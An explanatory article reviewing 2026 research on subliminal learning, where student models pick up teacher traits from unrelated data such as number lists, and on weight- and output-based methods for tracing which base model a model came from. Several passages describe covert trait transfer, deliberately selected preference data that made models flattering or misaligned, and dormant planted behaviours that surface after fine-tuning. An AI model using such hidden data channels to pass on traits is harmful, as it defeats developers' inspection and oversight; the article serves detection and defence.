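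Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier, and Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs, using only images of random noise. It then classifies digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

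### Why a shared start matters

The teacher's digit training changed the hidden layers that all 13 outputs use, so it also changed the spare outputs. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens when a student imitates such side effects. Suppose teacher and student both start at the weights $\theta_0$, and training then moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

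$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. If $\Delta_T$ was a gradient step on some task, a small enough student step also lowers the student's loss on that task, unless the product is zero.

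In a simple example, a teacher and a student each output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and start with weights $(0, 0)$. Training on the input $(1, 1)$, which stands for the trait, moves the teacher to $(0.1, 0.1)$, where it outputs 0.2 on that input. On the unrelated input $(1, 0)$, the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. A training step of size 0.5 toward the teacher's output moves the student to $(0.05, 0)$, which raises its output on the trait input from 0 to 0.05. A student that started at $(0.3, -0.3)$ would also output 0 on the trait input, but the same step would move it to $(0.2, -0.3)$ and lower that output to −0.1, further from the teacher's 0.2.

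The theorem requires that the teacher and student start from identical weights, that the teacher's weights have barely changed since then, and that the student takes a single small training step towards the teacher's exact outputs. Language models train for many steps, usually on sampled text instead of exact probabilities, and the researchers filter that text first. The theorem doesn't directly cover the most famous result, the number experiment, because the teacher's trait there comes from an instruction and its weights haven't changed at all.

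Kitkana and Arora studied the digit classifier's training after the first step. In 78% of steps, the gradient for matching the spare outputs also pointed towards better digit classification, but only slightly. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. In a second version of the experiment, they removed the shared part whenever the two gradients agreed. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The effect therefore came from a tiny bias repeated over the whole run. A drawback of this method as a defence is that it requires labelled examples of the trait the developer wants to keep out.

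A small network can pick up a teacher's traits without having identical starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random hidden layers and kept only the output layers in common with the teacher. With enough spare outputs, the student still learned to classify digits, even when it had a different architecture. Replacing the layer that reads out the digits reduced accuracy to chance, because training on the spare outputs never adjusts that layer.

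### What carries the trait

Schrodi and colleagues traced the trait to *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would predict different next numbers. Brockers and colleagues put these at about 5% of all tokens, and Nief and colleagues report that excluding them from training eliminates the effect. These findings identify which tokens carry the trait, but they don't explain how training on those tokens gives a model a favourite animal. An early explanation was that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", but Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still passed without entangled tokens.

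Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector from the teacher. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. The researchers computed the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the cat instruction and with a neutral one. Training on the teacher's number lists shifted the student's activations in a closely matching direction, while a control student's shift had a similarity to the teacher's vector of only about 0.1. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote its lists, with the instruction still in place, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the effect.

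The vector also helps predict which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire a preference more strongly when its vector was better at steering the original model, with a correlation of 0.75. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not pass at all. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that this account explains most of the effect in Qwen but not all of it.

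The form of the signal seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia-160M models but 5–36% in OLMo models with a billion weights. When earlier researchers shuffled the numbers across lists for larger models, most of the effect disappeared, so the order or context of the numbers probably matters more in those models.

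### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments trained the student with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the weights and learning a small correction to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended strongly on the correction's rank, a measure of its size. With Qwen's usual system prompt, mentions of wolves rose from 1.0% at rank 2 to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512. Updating all the weights removed the effect, and Blank and colleagues saw the same in three models. They also found no transfer with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for every weight.

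The effect also depended on the context around the data. One student that was trained with a system prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA settings and context.

Trait transfer is fragile, but calling it an artifact is too strong. It occurred in the digit classifiers without LoRA. Tang and colleagues also got transfer in Pythia-160M while updating every weight with plain gradient descent, which contradicts both negative findings, at least for a small model. The failures with full fine-tuning came from datasets of about 10,000 examples. With a tuned learning rate and far more data, up to a million examples, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B also passes on the trait.

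Hu and colleagues offer further evidence that the trait is in the data whether or not a student picks it up. They recovered the trait from lists that had not changed the student's preferences. They then produced the effect in models that had shown none by training only the student's word embeddings or by adding extra tokens to its system prompt. LoRA seems to determine how easily a student acquires the trait, and a low rank lets the student acquire it from little data.

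### How close the relationship must be

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models with different starting weights, but Tang and colleagues searched more thoroughly, using thousands of runs. Their table separates a model's initial random weights from its pretraining data. A student counts as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median rise among affected students, in percentage points.

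| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different random weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
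| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary. It still matters a great deal in practice, and sharing the finished pretrained model matters most. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay in one loss basin. In OLMo, sharing only the random initial weights was no better than sharing only the data. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

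Closely related teachers no longer had an advantage in another kind of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even when the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply within one model and almost vanished from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia, so much of this effect is easier to explain than transfer through number lists.

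### Neighbouring traits and pictures

A student can also end up with a trait its teacher didn't have. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) made each teacher prefer one of 30 colours, cities or animals, then measured how the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers changed. Training on lists from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. Chance alone would give 97%, so the lists do favour the teacher's trait, though imprecisely.

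Zhao and Zhong found that related traits often shifted the number probabilities in similar ways, and that this similarity correlated with transfer at 0.28 to 0.72 across twelve settings. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) instead treats the teacher as essentially a random network, so an instruction about tigers and one about lions need not produce similar lists. The correlations are hard to explain if the link between traits and numbers is purely random.

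In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on number lists and then used it to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the lists came from a teacher model with a preference for cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles hardly changed, even though the model's internal representations of images had moved towards them.

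Researchers also trained students on lists from teachers that expressed hatred of an animal or colour instead of love for it. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-hating teachers named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did carry over for crimson, which students of crimson-hating teachers named as a favourite in 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of crimson-loving teachers. So the topic passes from teacher to student more reliably than the attitude towards it.

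### Training on a relative's answers

A developer who trains a model on answers from another model with the same starting weights can't rely on reading those answers to detect the traits they pass on. Suppose each number list is 1% more likely with the owl instruction than without it. One list reveals almost nothing, but 10,000 lists together are about $10^{43}$ times as likely with the instruction. Syla and Li's lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) explain that many weak correlations in fine-tuning data add up to a large push in one direction, which inspecting examples one at a time misses.

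Using a teacher built on a different base model lowers the risk of passing on traits through number lists, but it doesn't protect against someone deliberately selecting training examples to pass them on. Syla and Li describe a way to select ordinary preference examples (pairs of a better and a worse answer) where a hidden instruction would reinforce the ranking. Hu and colleagues used this method to select examples that made models flattering or misaligned, and the effect carried over to different student models.

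Testing the student is more informative than reading its training data, provided the tests cover related traits and use the system prompt from training. The best comparison is a control student trained on answers from a version of the teacher without the suspected trait. A developer who only bought the answers may be unable to produce this control.

Software can also search the data for a hidden instruction. Hu and colleagues find an artificial prompt that makes the data as predictable as possible to a model, then have that model put the prompt into words. Their method named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did. Their theory is based on the assumption that the teacher's trait came from an instruction, so the method may work less well when the trait is in the teacher's weights. Amjith and colleagues instead translate the student's weight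 changes into words. This identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, including traits that never appeared in the generated images.

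## Finding out what a model was built from

To test whether a model inherited a behaviour, an experimenter needs to know which model its weights came from. Companies don't always disclose this. Cursor announced Composer 2 on March 19, 2026 as a new Cursor model and did not mention that it was based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A user then found "kimi-k2p5" in the identifier that Cursor's software used for the model, as Çelebi reported in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (2026).

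Cursor confirmed the finding. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a company vice president said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) differs slightly, attributing the discovery to Moonshot employees and applying the quarter only to pretraining. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, so the dispute was about disclosure rather than theft.

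If Moonshot's training accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. But later training can use a lot of compute while changing few weights, so Cursor's share of the compute doesn't necessarily match its share of influence on Composer 2's behaviour.

The model's origin also became a political issue. In April, two US House committees began investigating Cursor's maker, Anysphere, over its use of Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). By November, Anysphere had told the committees it planned to explore phasing out such models, as Faisal reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026).

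A survey by Horwitz and colleagues, cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), found that more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Developers can name a base model on each model's page, but they don't have to, and nobody verifies the entry.

### Why ancestry matters for safety

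A weakness in a base model tends to carry over to its descendants. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks developed on a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than attacks developed on unrelated models did. Researchers who find a flaw in a popular base model therefore need to know which models descend from it to decide whom to warn.

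Someone could also plant a behaviour in a base model. Such a behaviour can lie dormant while the developer tests the base model and appear only after a customer fine-tunes it, so passing those tests doesn't show that the model's descendants are safe. Knowing which base model a model came from can help to find the problem. Ogawa and colleagues cite a detection method that works less well without the base model's weights.

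It also matters which model is the parent, because a child can inherit its parent's flaws, but a flaw introduced while fine-tuning the child does not affect the parent.

### What the tests compare

The simplest test treats the weights of each of two models as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine between the lists. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model and the model it started from score close to 1. Two random lists of $n$ numbers typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.0014 for 500,000 weights, so unrelated models score close to 0. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

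This test depends on the arbitrary order of the units in each layer. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled units in fine-tuned versions of four public models. The cosine with the base model fell by more than 93% each time, although the models worked as before.

Their own method avoids this problem. Language models consist of residual blocks, which compute a correction and add it to their input. Within a block, one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, leads from the input to the hidden units, and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, leads back. Thakur and Khoury compare the product $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. If a matrix $P$ reorders the hidden units, then

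$$(W_{\text{out}}P^\top)(PW_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}},$$

because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix. The order of the hidden units therefore has no effect on the comparison.

### Removing chance similarity

The products of two unrelated models can still resemble each other, because training gives every residual network a component along the identity matrix. Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

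$$E = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the number of rows. They call the remainder, scaled to length 1, a *centred residual signature*. The lineage score is the cosine between two models' signatures, averaged over matching blocks.

For example, two unrelated models might have the products

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & -5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 1 \\ 1 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

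Their cosine is $32/34$, or 0.94, which looks like strong evidence of shared ancestry. But the diagonal entries average −4 in both matrices, and subtracting that average leaves

$$E_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose cosine is 0. The effect is smaller in real networks. In small language models, centring lowered the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

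Thakur and Khoury tested the score on 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights. In 21 of the pairs, one model was descended from the other. They also compared LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model compared with its possible parent | Lineage score |
|---|---|
| Small model, compressed | 0.999 |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Small model, 30–70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
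| Small model, distilled from the other | 0.002 |
| Small model, trained independently | 0.003 |
| LLaMA-2-7B's chat version | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.336 |
| Seven independent models with LLaMA-2's architecture | at most 0.0004 |

Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, both among the language models and among 52 pairs of small networks that were not language models. The plain cosine also separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, so the new score has an advantage only when units have changed order. CodeLlama scored much lower than the chat version because of its extensive continued pretraining, but still far higher than the unrelated models.

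### Setting the threshold

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on curves of how widely the attention weights vary in each layer. The group gave a range of about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models, so the score looks like strong evidence that Huawei's model was derived from Alibaba's, which Huawei denied.

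The 0.927 correlation between Pangu and Qwen looks less unusual in a larger comparison. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied the same measure to 27 pairs of independently trained models, and five pairs scored above 0.927, including LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. Pairs with a shared base scored at least 0.997, but most had probably changed much less than Pangu would have if it came from Qwen, so the correlation alone can't settle whether it did.

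Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score among models known to be unrelated. If an unrelated suspect is no different in kind from $n$ such models, its chance of scoring above them all is at most $1/(n+1)$. LLaMA-2 had only seven unrelated models, so this guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most one in eight. The wide gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is stronger evidence than this guarantee.

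### Spectral fingerprints

Chen and colleagues also developed a fingerprint that works on models of different sizes. For each weight matrix, they compute

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The result equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it measures the matrix's overall size. They plot this size across the layers, stretch the shorter curve if one model has fewer layers, and correlate the two curves. The final score is an average over seven kinds of matrix.

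Pairs of independently trained models scored 0.31 on average. Pairs of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion weights, scored 0.65, and pairs with a shared base scored at least 0.997. Chen and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a random pair from the more closely related group scores higher than a random pair from the less closely related one. The AUC was 1.000 for shared-base against same-series pairs, but 0.850 for same-series against independent pairs. For example, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored 0.62 although trained independently, while two sizes of LLaMA-2 scored 0.45.

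The study covers more than 110 pairs, but only 57 are distinct. The rest are copies with slight random noise added to the weights. This noise lowered the score for two sizes of Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03, so the fingerprint is much better at detecting a shared base than a looser family relationship.

### Scanning a public model

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to make such tests easier to run. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes, sampling weights from the same positions in every model of the same shape. It combines four kinds of evidence, including the plain cosine and singular values, into a probability of shared ancestry. If one kind is unavailable, the tool substitutes the average for unrelated models. It reports a match at a probability of 0.90 or higher and treats 0.50 to 0.90 as inconclusive, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than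 a missed match.

They tested it on 13 models with well-documented parents and 107 unrelated pairs. It identified all 13 parents and produced no false matches. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66, which is in the inconclusive range.

The test is too small to establish a very low error rate. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, the result would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8% at 95% confidence. Small error rates matter because one scan can compare a model with all 37 base models in the tool's database. With an error rate of 1% per comparison, about 31% of unrelated models would match at least one base model if the errors were independent.

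The tool can miss a model's parent when the model was made by enlarging that parent. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which grew from 32 to 48 layers, because it can't yet align models with different numbers of layers. Bin Adil and Aamir expected this and left SOLAR-10.7B out of the main results.

A model can also have several parents if a developer merges their weights, usually by some form of averaging. The sampled weights $y$ of the merged model are then roughly the same mixture of the parents' samples $x_i$:

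$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The tool searches for the shares $\alpha_i$ that fit best. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it needs the right list of candidates. When the list for a descendant of Monarch-7B omitted its true parent, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

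### Testing without the weights

Customers can't apply these methods to a model like Composer 2, which they can use only through Cursor's service. Some tests, however, need only a model's outputs. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a false-positive rate close to zero for one such test, across five base models and about 700 variants.

Ogawa and colleagues try to recover a whole family tree, including the direction of descent, from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of its training examples, and later descendants tend to keep some of that increase. Let $\delta_\tau(f \to m)$ be the average rise in log-probability per token on examples of task $\tau$ between a candidate parent $f$ and a model $m$. If $f$ is the true parent, only the task used to fine-tune $m$ should show a large change.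 The score is therefore

$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\left(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\right),$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest changes and $\delta_{\min}$ is the lowest.

Suppose someone fine-tuned a base model on mathematics and then on summarising to produce $m$. The table gives invented changes for four candidate parents.

| Candidate parent | Mathematics | Summarising | Translation | Score |
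|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parent | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Original base model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sibling trained on translation | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Child of $m$ trained on translation | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The true parent scores highest, and the child's negative score means the direction is wrong. The method scores every pair of models and chooses the tree with the highest total.

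Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models. It found the right parent for 74.0% of models when they used the actual training examples, and for 55.8% when they used other examples of the same tasks. A method based on similar outputs was right for 62.0% with the training examples and 50.7% with the others, and treating every model as a direct child of the base would be right for 31.7%. In the main tests, the user had to know the original base model and all the tasks, and no model could be missing from the tree. A simple distance measure that used the models' weights found every parent–child link, but not which model was the parent.

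### What a match leaves open

Tests that compare weights can't detect distillation into a freshly initialized network. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored no higher than unrelated models, although distillation made their predictions agree more often with the teacher's. If the student started from an existing base model, the tests identify that base instead of the teacher. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the Qwen model it started from and got a score of 0.999. That score identifies the source of its weights but doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers it trained on. A lineage test is still useful here because traits pass through a teacher's answers most easily when teacher and student share starting weights.

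The scores also don't measure how much behaviour a model inherited, so CodeLlama's 0.336 doesn't mean that it kept a third of LLaMA-2's behaviour. Chen and colleagues' second measure compares the main directions in two models' weight matrices and is more sensitive to later training. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they increased the fine-tuning data from 5,200 to 52,000 examples. But it fell to 0.357 when they compressed Qwen2.5-7B to four bits per weight, which involved no new training examples.

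Tracing a particular tendency to the parent model still requires behavioural tests. Now that outsiders know Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, they can compare how the two models behave, but only Cursor can run the stronger test of repeating Composer 2's training on a different base model.
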